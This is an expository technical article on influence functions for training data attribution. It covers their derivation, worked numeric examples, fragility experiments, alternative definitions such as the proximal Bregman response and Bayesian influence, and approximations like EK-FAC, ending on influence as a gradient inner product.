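# Influence functions in deep learning and their invariance to similarity and transformation

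## What an influence function is

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The idea comes from statistics, where it helped people find single data points that distort a result. Machine-learning researchers use it mostly for training data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour to the training examples that contributed to it. They start from a query (the text or prediction whose sources they want to find), and the method gives each training example an influence score for that query. The score relates two pieces of data through a model, so it looks a little like a measure of similarity. Whether it is one, and whether it stays the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, depends on exactly what the score estimates.

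### Retraining without one example

The simplest test of whether a training example mattered is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define the leave-one-out effect as the model's loss on a test example after retraining without the training example, minus its loss before retraining. The loss measures how badly a model does on an example, so a positive difference means the model does worse without the training example.

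Measuring the effect of each of the $N$ training examples by leaving it out and retraining takes $N+1$ training runs, one on the full data and one for each omission. This is practical for a regression on fifty points but too expensive for large language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of a single pretraining run (the long first stage of training, on a huge body of text) in the millions of dollars.

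Training usually begins from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, and that variation can hide the effect of removing one example. Averaging over repeated runs helps, but slowly. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating one example's effect with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ requires training at least on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

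An influence function avoids the retraining by measuring how fast the model would begin to change if the example's weight moved slightly from its present value. This rate is a derivative, and it can be computed from a single trained model.

### From robust statistics to deep learning

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what he described as "the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional". An estimator is a rule that turns data into a number, such as the mean. Hampel treated the rule as a function of the whole distribution of the data and looked at how its result moves when a sliver of that distribution shifts onto one point $x$. With $T$ for the estimator, $P$ for the distribution and $\delta_x$ for a distribution that sits entirely on $x$, the influence function is

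$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)P + t\,\delta_x\big) - T(P)}{t}.$$

For the mean, the influence function is $x$ minus the mean. It grows without limit as $x$ moves away, so a single outlier can shift the mean arbitrarily far. For the median, the influence function stays bounded. Hampel wanted to know which estimators remain reliable when a few data points are bad, and the same concern motivated early work on regression. Hammoudeh and Lowd give an example where the data follow the line $y = 2x$ except for one point at $x = 5$, $y = 1.2$. That point tilts the least-squares line so far that it predicts every training value poorly.

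Other statisticians developed a similar idea by deleting cases. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the leave-one-out measure to Cook and Weisberg, who wrote in 1982 of "case deletion diagnostics". *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) dates computationally efficient approximations of the leave-one-out error to 1981 or earlier.

Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They wanted to trace an image classifier's prediction back to its training images, and they supplied algorithms that made the calculation feasible for models with many parameters. They also used the method to attack the classifier. For 335 of 591 test pictures of dogs and fish, changing one training picture by an amount too small to see flipped the classifier's answer. One version of the paper credits the underlying technique to Hampel, and another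 credits Cook and Weisberg. Both credits seem fair, since both lines of work lead to the formula below.

### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A model has parameters, written together as $\theta$: adjustable numbers, perhaps one of them for a simple average and billions for a language model. Write $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that make the average loss over the training data as small as possible:

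$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta), \qquad J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta).$$

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$, has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. At $\theta^*$ the average gradient over the training data is zero, because otherwise a small step would still lower the average loss. The gradients of individual examples are usually not zero, but they cancel in the average, since increasing a parameter can lower the loss on some examples while raising it on others.

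The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how the gradient changes as the parameters move, and so how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the loss curves steeply, the training data as a whole hold the parameters firmly, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of one. Where the loss is nearly flat, a weak pull can move the parameters a long way.

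### Deriving the formula

Take one example, $z_m$, and add its loss to the training objective with an extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta).$$

The weight $\epsilon$ can vary continuously, and setting it to 0 gives the model as trained. Each example already has weight $1/N$ in the average, so $\epsilon = 1/N$ amounts to adding a second copy of $z_m$, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ amounts to removing the original.

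At the new minimum the gradient of the new objective must vanish:

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

This equation ties $\theta^*$ to $\epsilon$ without giving an explicit expression for it. The implicit function theorem deals with such cases. In the form that *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses, it guarantees that near the starting point there is exactly one function $\theta^*(\epsilon)$ satisfying the equation, and that this function is differentiable, as long as the matrix of the equation's derivatives with respect to $\theta$ has an inverse. At $\epsilon = 0$ that matrix is the Hessian. Differentiating the equation with respect to $\epsilon$ then gives

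$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} + \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*).$$

Giving a training example more weight moves the parameters in the direction that lowers that example's loss, adjusted by the inverse Hessian. This adjustment makes the parameters move less in directions where the training loss curves more sharply.

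A shift in billions of parameters means little to a reader, so the last step translates it into some output of interest. Let $f(\theta)$ be any differentiable quantity that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a test image. By the chain rule,

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = \frac{df(\theta^*(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*).$$

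This is the influence of $z_m$ on $f$. Multiplying it by $\epsilon$ gives the estimated change in $f$, and for removal, with $\epsilon = -1/N$, the two minus signs cancel:

$$f(\theta^*_{-m}) - f(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*),$$

where $\theta^*_{-m}$ stands for the parameters after retraining without $z_m$. The argument needs a unique optimum that training has actually reached and a loss that curves upward in every direction around it, conditions that neural networks usually break.

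There is a second route, which some readers will find easier and which shows what the estimate leaves out. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) expands the zero-gradient condition around the old parameters. If $\Delta$ is the shift in the parameters, the expansion reads

$$0 \approx \epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*) + \big(H + \epsilon\,\nabla^2\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*)\big)\,\Delta.$$

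Solving for $\Delta$ and keeping only the part proportional to $\epsilon$ gives the same formula as before. This drops the term $\epsilon\,\nabla^2\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*)$, which is the example's own contribution to the curvature. The influence function therefore doesn't account for the change in curvature from removing an example.

The formula covers replacement as well as removal. Koh and Liang shift a small amount of weight from an example to an altered version of it, and the resulting derivative is the influence of the new version minus the influence of the old one. The alteration need not be small, because only the weight changes continuously. This matters for text, because wording cannot change by infinitesimal amounts. If a sentence and its paraphrase have the same influence on some output, the estimated effect on that output of swapping one for the other in the training data is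 zero.

### Five numbers

Suppose the training data are 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, the model is a single number $\theta$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The average loss is smallest at the mean, so $\theta^* = 5$. At $\theta^*$, the gradient for a point $z$ is $5 - z$, and the Hessian is 1.

For the point 10, the gradient is $-5$ and the derivative $d\theta^*/d\epsilon$ is $+5$, so giving 10 more weight raises the mean. Removing the point corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/5$, which gives an estimated change of $-1$. The true change is $-1.25$, since the mean of the remaining points 2, 4, 4 and 5 is 3.75.

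Now let $f$ be the model's loss on a query with value 3. Before any removal, the loss is $\tfrac12(5-3)^2 = 2$ and its gradient is 2. The table compares the estimates with exact recalculation.

| Point removed | Change in mean, estimated | Change in mean, exact | Change in loss on 3, estimated | Change in loss on 3, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.60 | +0.75 | +1.20 | +1.78 |
| 4 (one copy) | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.53 |
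| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −1.25 | −2.00 | −1.72 |

Each estimated change in the mean is four fifths of the exact change, because the influence function neglects curvature. The exact change has $1 + \epsilon = 0.8$ in the denominator where the influence function has 1. With a thousand points instead of five, the estimates would be 0.1% too small.

The loss columns contain a further error because the formula treats the loss on the query as a straight line when it is a parabola. The estimates still have the right signs and the right order from most helpful to most harmful. But ranking the points by size of effect gives the wrong top point, because the estimate puts 10 first and exact recalculation puts 2 first by a small margin. The point 5 scores zero because the model already fits it perfectly, so its gradient is zero.

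In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang ran the same kind of comparison on real data. They trained a logistic regression (a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum) on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that it got wrong. They then removed each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that test image, one at a time, and retrained the model each time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. They also tried a small neural network that had not finished converging, and the correlation was still 0.86. However, that network had only 2,616 parameters and each retraining started from the trained weights, so the result is weak evidence for much larger models trained from scratch.

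Computing with the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ takes a lot of computation, but leaving it out of the formula can change which training images look helpful. In a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 looks helpful for recognising a test image of a 7 if $H^{-1}$ is left out. When it is included, many of those 7s turn out to be harmful.

### Which sign means "helpful"

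Papers use different sign conventions for influence scores, so the sign is easy to misinterpret. Koh and Liang report the derivative of the test loss with respect to the training example's weight. Under this convention, a positive score means that the example is harmful, because giving it more weight raises the loss. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) interpret the sign the same way in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. In the example above, the point 10 has a score of $+10$ for the query 3.

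Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, start from removal instead. They drop the constant factor $1/N$ and get the same expression without its leading minus sign. A positive score now means that removing the example would raise the loss on the query, so the example supported the model's behaviour. Under this convention, the point 10 scores $-10$. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies influence functions to language tasks, also counts support as positive. It then standardises the scores across the training set, so a positive score strictly means that the example was more supportive than average.

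Grosse and colleagues measure influence on a log-probability, which rises as the model gets better at the query, whereas a loss falls. Positive influence therefore means support without a change of sign. Hammoudeh and Lowd call examples with positive influence in this sense "proponents" and the rest "opponents", which is less confusing than relying on signs.

### The formula for a language model

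A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its loss on a training sequence $z$ with tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$ adds up how surprising each token was after the ones before it:

$$\mathcal{L}(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta).$$

For the query, Grosse and colleagues take a prompt $z_p$ and a completion $z_c$, and let the measured output be the log-probability of the completion after the prompt, $f(\theta) = \log p(z_c \mid z_p;\theta)$. Since the training loss is itself a negative log-probability, the minus signs cancel again:

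$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = \nabla\log p(z_c \mid z_p;\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla\log p(z_m;\theta^*).$$

A positive score means that one more copy of the training sequence $z_m$ would make the completion more probable. For example, with the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", a passage about Washington's Thanksgiving proclamation of 1789 scores highly in a model with 52 billion parameters.

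The completion can be any text, whether or not the model wrote it, because any text has a log-probability under the model. A researcher can therefore compare the scores for a sentence, a reworded version of it, or a name on its own. The log-probability of a completion is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the influence on the whole completion is the sum of the influences on its tokens.

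For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, far too many to store or invert, so Grosse and colleagues use a compact approximation. They compute the product of the inverse matrix and the query's gradient once per query, after which each training sequence requires only one gradient and one dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results). Even so, computing gradients for the entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as the pretraining did. They therefore shared each pass over the data among dozens of queries and searched only a fraction of the corpus. The "most influential" sequences in their results are the most influential of those they searched, and they expect to have missed some that would have scored higher.

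## What the score means in a deep network

The derivation in the previous section assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian is invertible. Deep networks usually violate all three assumptions. With small changes, the formula still produces a score, but researchers disagree about what that score estimates.

### How the assumptions fail

Deep networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well. An influence function is a derivative at the trained parameters, so it can only estimate how the nearby minimum would shift. A model retrained from scratch may end up near a different minimum, and the estimate doesn't account for the change this causes.

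Training also tends to stop early, because compute is limited or longer training would make the model worse on new data. The average gradient isn't zero at that point, so further training would change the parameters even if no example were removed. If someone removes an example and then trains to convergence, much of the change comes from the extra training. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) regard that part of the change as a nuisance and consider it an advantage that influence functions leave it out.

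The missing inverse does the most direct damage. A Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and the curvature of the loss along each one is an eigenvalue. Write $h_k$ for the $k$-th eigenvalue, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ for the components of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient along that direction. Up to sign, the influence score is

$$\sum_k \frac{a_k\,b_k}{h_k}.$$

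In a flat direction, $h_k$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. In a nearly flat direction, dividing by $h_k = 0.001$ multiplies the term by 1,000, so a direction that hardly affects the training loss can dominate the score. A negative eigenvalue, which can occur when training stops early, reverses the sign of its term. Along that direction, the formula wrongly predicts that giving an example more weight will raise the example's own loss.

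Koh and Liang's remedy was to damp the Hessian by adding $\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. Every $h_k$ becomes $h_k + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the factor of 1,000 drops to about 91, while the factor for a direction with $h_k = 10$ hardly changes. Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$ to the training loss, so a damped score instead estimates how the model would respond if it also had to stay close to its present parameters.

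### The fragility experiments

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured how much accuracy the estimates lose. They first trained a network with one hidden layer of five units on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. The network was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. After 60,000 training steps, they removed examples one at a time and continued training from the trained parameters for 7,500 steps. They then compared the actual changes with the estimates by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and near 0 if they are unrelated.

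With weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse, and the correlation was 0.508 even after damping. In another test on the same data, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding depth also lowered it.

Basu and colleagues then studied image classifiers, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. The table gives their Spearman correlations, with the networks roughly in order of depth.

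| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The decline with depth is fairly clear, but the benefit of weight decay is less clear because two of the networks did better without it on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from a single test image, and the correlation can vary widely between test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 in the small network on MNIST. In that same network, the estimates were good for the 100 most influential training images but much worse for images with low scores.

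On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. They suspected that the measured effects of removing an image were unreliable, as well as the estimates. When they trained the model for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. The cause of the fragility remained in dispute. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and their metrics, and still described the proposed reason as unclear.

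### The proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues had by then offered an explanation. In their view the estimates are accurate, but they answer a different question from the one that retraining answers. To state that question, they replace the training loss with another loss for which the model's present parameters $\theta^s$ are already optimal, even if training stopped early. Let $y_i(\theta)$ be the model's outputs on training example $i$, and $L_i(y)$ the loss on that example as a function of the outputs. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is

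$$r(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\,y_i(\theta^s)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

where $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence

$$D_i(y,y^s) = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top (y-y^s).$$

The divergence is the gap between the loss and its tangent at the current output. It is zero when the output does not change and, for the usual losses, positive otherwise. With squared error or cross-entropy (the loss that language models use), minimising it is equivalent to training on the model's own current predictions instead of the true labels. Removing $z_m$ corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$ here. The PBRF therefore describes a model that gets worse on $z_m$ while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to their current values.

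This definition also explains a substitution that practitioners had been making for convenience. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the loss on one example splits into two parts:

$$\nabla^2_\theta L_i = J_i^\top H_{y,i}\,J_i + \sum_k \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial y_k}\,\nabla^2_\theta\, y_k .$$

$J_i$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $H_{y,i}$ is the curvature of the loss in the outputs. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ is the average of $J_i^\top H_{y,i} J_i$ over the training data. It omits the sum on the right, which contains the network's own curvature. If $D_i$ replaces $L_i$, the first derivative in the outputs is zero at $\theta^s$, so the sum is zero and omitting it introduces no error. The derivative of the PBRF at $\epsilon = 0$ is therefore exactly $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^s)$, as *Steering by Influence* (2026)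 stresses. For losses that are convex in the outputs, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $G+\lambda I$ is invertible for any positive $\lambda$. Grosse and colleagues use this version for language models.

To test the account, Bae and colleagues divided the difference between the influence estimate and the result of full retraining into five parts. Three arise because the estimate describes a different procedure, one that starts from the trained model instead of from scratch, stays close to that model, and replaces the training loss when training has stopped early. The other two are errors from treating a curve as a straight line and from inverting the matrix only approximately. Across image, regression and language tasks, the first three parts accounted for most of the difference. In a small two-layer language model, unfinished training contributed most.

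They also deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the changes from retraining from the start, continued training, and the PBRF. The Pearson correlations were −0.55, 0.22 and 0.98, respectively, for a simple network on MNIST, and 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81 for a 20-layer network. With only 20 examples, the low correlations are imprecise, and deleting random examples is a harder test than deleting the most influential ones, as Basu and colleagues mostly did. The predictions don't always match the PBRF closely either. For LeNet, the rank correlation was only 0.52.

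Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) object in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that the PBRF is built to resemble influence functions. I think this means a high correlation with the PBRF can show that the calculation is sound, but not that a developer who retrains will see the predicted effect. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which extends the method to groups of examples, also evaluates its estimates against the PBRF, so its results should be read with the same caution. Bae and colleagues argue, however, that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't depend on exact retraining.

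### A distribution over training runs

Another account keeps retraining as the standard but changes what it should predict. Since two runs on identical data give different models, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the outcome of training as a random draw. Let $X$ be some measurement on a model trained on all the data, such as its loss on a query, and $Y$ the same measurement on a model trained without $z_m$. The distributional influence of $z_m$ is a chosen difference between the two distributions:

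- the change in the mean, $\mathbb{E}(X)-\mathbb{E}(Y)$;
- the increase in variance, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X)$;
- the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

They connect this to the influence formula through unrolled differentiation, which follows a training run step by step and calculates how the final parameters depend on an example's weight. They prove that, as training continues with shrinking steps and settles into a local minimum, this derivative approaches the influence function plus a component along flat directions. The minimum need not be unique, but the proof requires that training converge and that the example's gradient have no component in the flat directions. In a regression on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two derivatives reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat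 component hardly affected the predictions.

A separate proof models the trained parameters as draws from a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as the loss rises. When nearly all the probability sits at the lowest loss, shifting each draw by its influence function is, to leading order, the best small shift for turning the original distribution into the one with the example down-weighted. Shifting several trained models by their influence estimates therefore gives an approximate sample of retrained models. The proofs are less informative about a language model whose developers stop training well short of convergence.

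On this account, the failures in the fragility experiments could be mostly noise. Removing one example barely moves the distribution, so a comparison of single runs mainly measures the difference between two draws. Researchers can test this against Bae and colleagues' explanation that the scores measure something other than the effect of retraining. If noise is to blame, averaging over many runs should bring the retraining results into line with the scores, whereas a gap should remain if Bae and colleagues are right.

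### Further training from the final model

Someone who downloads a finished model often can't repeat its training at all. Wei and colleagues propose a standard for that situation. Starting from the final parameters $\theta^f$, they train a little further on all the data, and again from the same point without $z_m$. The score is the expected difference,

$$a_m = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[f\big(\theta^f+\Delta\theta(\mathcal{D}_{-m},\xi)\big) - f\big(\theta^f+\Delta\theta(\mathcal{D},\xi)\big)\Big],$$

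where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{D}_{-m}$ is the data without $z_m$, $\Delta\theta$ is the resulting change in the parameters and $\xi$ stands for the random order of the data. Subtracting the run on the full data removes the effect of training for longer.

The score measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, which can differ from how much the example contributed to the model. An example seen early in training might have led it to one minimum rather than another, and continuing training from the final parameters can't reveal that.

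Their derivation also includes a correction that standard methods omit. If training on the full data would still move the parameters by $\Delta\theta(\mathcal{D})$, the gradient in the influence formula should become $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^f) + \nabla^2\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^f)\,\Delta\theta(\mathcal{D})$. Practitioners usually assume the extra term is small, partly because it is awkward to compute.

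### The Bayesian influence function

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting a matrix altogether. They consider a cloud of parameter settings around the trained model, with more probability where the training loss is low:

$$p_\gamma(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

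The number $\gamma$ sets how tightly the cloud stays around the trained parameters. The Bayesian influence of $z_m$ on a measurement $f$ is the rate at which the average of $f$ over the cloud changes with the weight of $z_m$. By a standard result from statistical physics this equals

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_m,f) = -\mathrm{Cov}_\gamma\big(\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big).$$

If $f$ is the loss on a query, the score depends on whether that loss and the training example's loss rise and fall together as the parameters vary. To estimate the score, Kreer and colleagues run noisy training steps that keep pulling the parameters back towards $\theta^*$, record both losses at each step, and compute their covariance.

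When the cloud is roughly a bell curve around a minimum, the leading term is the damped influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping. Further terms depend on the curvature of the two losses. In the previous section's example with the numbers 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, the Bayesian version with $\gamma = 0$ estimates the effect of removing 10 on the query's loss as −1.98, close to the influence function's −2.00. The further terms could matter much more in a deep network. The score also depends on $\gamma$ and on a temperature that controls how widely the cloud spreads. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose either.

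### Where the accounts agree and disagree

The accounts agree to first order if the model has a single minimum and has been trained fully to it, with no damping or other term pulling the parameters towards their current values. Every training run then reaches the same parameters, further training gives the same result as retraining, and the classical formula is the leading term of both the PBRF and the Bayesian influence function.

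Stopping training early is enough to make the definitions give different results. Suppose training on the five numbers stopped at $\theta = 4$ instead of reaching their mean, 5. The table shows the change in $\theta$ that each definition assigns to removing the number 10.

| Definition | Change in $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Train to the minimum without 10, compare with the stopped model | −0.25 |
| Train to the minimum without 10, compare with training to the minimum on all the data | −1.25 |
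| PBRF, no damping | −1.50 |
| Influence function, no damping | −1.20 |
| Influence function with the correction for unfinished training | −1.00 |
| PBRF, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.67 |
| Influence function, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.60 |
| Bayesian influence function, $\gamma = 0$ | −1.00 |

The simple comparison makes 10 look almost irrelevant, because the stopped value happens to be close to 3.75, the mean of the other four numbers. All the other definitions make it important, to different degrees. In this model, damping halves the influence estimate for every example, so the ranking stays the same. In a network with many parameters, damping shrinks the estimate more along some directions than others, which can change the ranking.

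When influence is measured over several training runs, the most influential example can depend on the measure used. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal shifted the average prediction most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs, and that point was the most influential by Wasserstein distance. A score from a single model can't show this effect because it doesn't measure variation between runs.

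### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The Gauss–Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so inverting it is no more practical. Koh and Liang used iterative methods that need only products of the matrix with a vector, but these become slow with many parameters or queries. Most work on language models uses an approximation of the matrix that requires less computation.

The best known is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix and ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer. Take a layer with input vector $a$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, with targets sampled from the model's own predictions. The gradient for the layer's weights is the outer product $\delta a^\top$, so the block is the average of $(aa^\top)\otimes(\delta\delta^\top)$.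 The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. EK-FAC assumes that the two factors are uncorrelated, so that the average of the product becomes a product of averages:

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top].$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has $10^{12}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ have a million each. The method next computes the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, which combine in pairs to form eigenvectors of the whole block. Multiplying the matching eigenvalues would give the block's eigenvalues if the assumption held. The "eigenvalue correction" replaces each product with the average squared component of the sampled gradients along that eigenvector. To apply the inverse, one writes a gradient in terms of these eigenvectors,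 divides each component by its corrected eigenvalue plus $\lambda$, and converts back.

Fitting $A$ and $S$ on more data doesn't remove the error from the assumed structure. Kreer and colleagues describe a 2025 method, ASTRA, that uses EK-FAC as a starting point and then refines the answer with hundreds of further updates per query. They also note that EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers, so a language model's score leaves out part of the network.

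TrackStar, by Chang and colleagues, instead compresses each gradient into a much shorter vector $\phi$ by random projection and replaces the Hessian with the autocorrelation matrix of the compressed gradients, the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over examples. This matrix has large eigenvalues in directions where many examples have large gradients. Applying its inverse reduces the weight of those directions, so what most texts have in common affects the score less. TrackStar also rescales gradients with statistics from the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters during training. Because the vectors are short, a researcher can store one for every training example and search them all. According to Kreer and colleagues, TrackStar has been applied to a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of text, though the stored vectors can take up 87 terabytes.

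GradSim (or Grad-Dot) drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. The damped formula gives the same ranking when $\lambda$ is very large, because $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ approaches $I/\lambda$ and the constant factor doesn't affect the ranking. Wei and colleagues derive the same dot product by approximating further training to first order.

### Accuracy against retraining

Because single deletions are so noisy, recent comparisons mostly use the linear datamodelling score. Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data, predict each result from the influence scores, and correlate the predictions with the actual results. Kreer and colleagues did this for a network of about 2 million parameters on CIFAR-10, repeating the experiment five times. EK-FAC and the Bayesian influence function performed about equally well, though the Bayesian function did slightly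 better on smaller datasets. Both consistently beat GradSim and TRAK, an earlier projection method that TrackStar refines. Curvature therefore helps predict the results of retraining, at least in a small image model.

Influence functions do less well in the ranking when the scores are compared with the effects of further training. Wei and colleagues tested small networks on tables of data, a CIFAR-10 image classifier, and BERT (a language model from 2018) on the sentiment of sentences, averaging over 100 random orders of the data. GradSim generally matched the first steps of further training best, but its agreement fell as training went on. Agreement for influence methods stayed steady but never reached GradSim's peak. Agreement was much lower for images and text than for tables. Averaging over more runs improved agreement in every case, though often by too little to see. This supports noise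 as an explanation for the disagreement, but on this evidence it is only a partial one.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice, and presents the PBRF as the way to give the method a sounder basis. Few studies of language models have checked influence scores directly against retraining. Kreer and colleagues did so by fine-tuning the 14-million-parameter Pythia-14M. EK-FAC beat the Bayesian influence function in that test, which they attributed to the difficulty of sampling in language models. For larger Pythia models they compared only running time and memory, because retraining would have taken too much compute. On the largest, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster for a small set of queries, but they did not test whether either method's scores were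 right.

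## Influence as a similarity measure, and the invariances its formula guarantees

Without its constant factor $1/N$, and with the sign chosen so that positive means support, the influence formula reads

$$s(q,z) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z,$$

where $g_q$ is the query's gradient and $g_z$ is the training example's. Like a dot product, it takes two vectors and returns one number, so one can read it as a measure of how alike two texts are for a given model. The inverse Hessian makes it an unusual measure of likeness, and it also keeps the score constant under some changes that alter simpler comparisons of gradients.

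### An inner product of two gradients

Koh and Liang derive the formula for a loss whose Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction. Under that condition $s$ is an inner product, which is a generalised dot product with its own notion of length and angle. It is linear in each gradient, gives the same number when the gradients change places, and is positive for any nonzero gradient paired with itself. Splitting the inverse Hessian into two equal factors turns the score back into an ordinary dot product:

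$$s(q,z) = \big(H^{-1/2}g_q\big)\cdot\big(H^{-1/2}g_z\big).$$

Each text's vector is its gradient, with the steeply curved directions scaled down relative to the flat ones. Two texts score highly if their vectors are long and point in roughly the same direction.

The order of the formula's two sides doesn't matter, so two passages support each other equally if both sides use the log-probability of a whole text. This symmetry can fail if the query is a completion after a prompt, because training on the whole passage also teaches the model to predict the prompt. Some other queries can't be swapped with a training sentence at all. For example, the query in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a language model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, so it involves two sentences.

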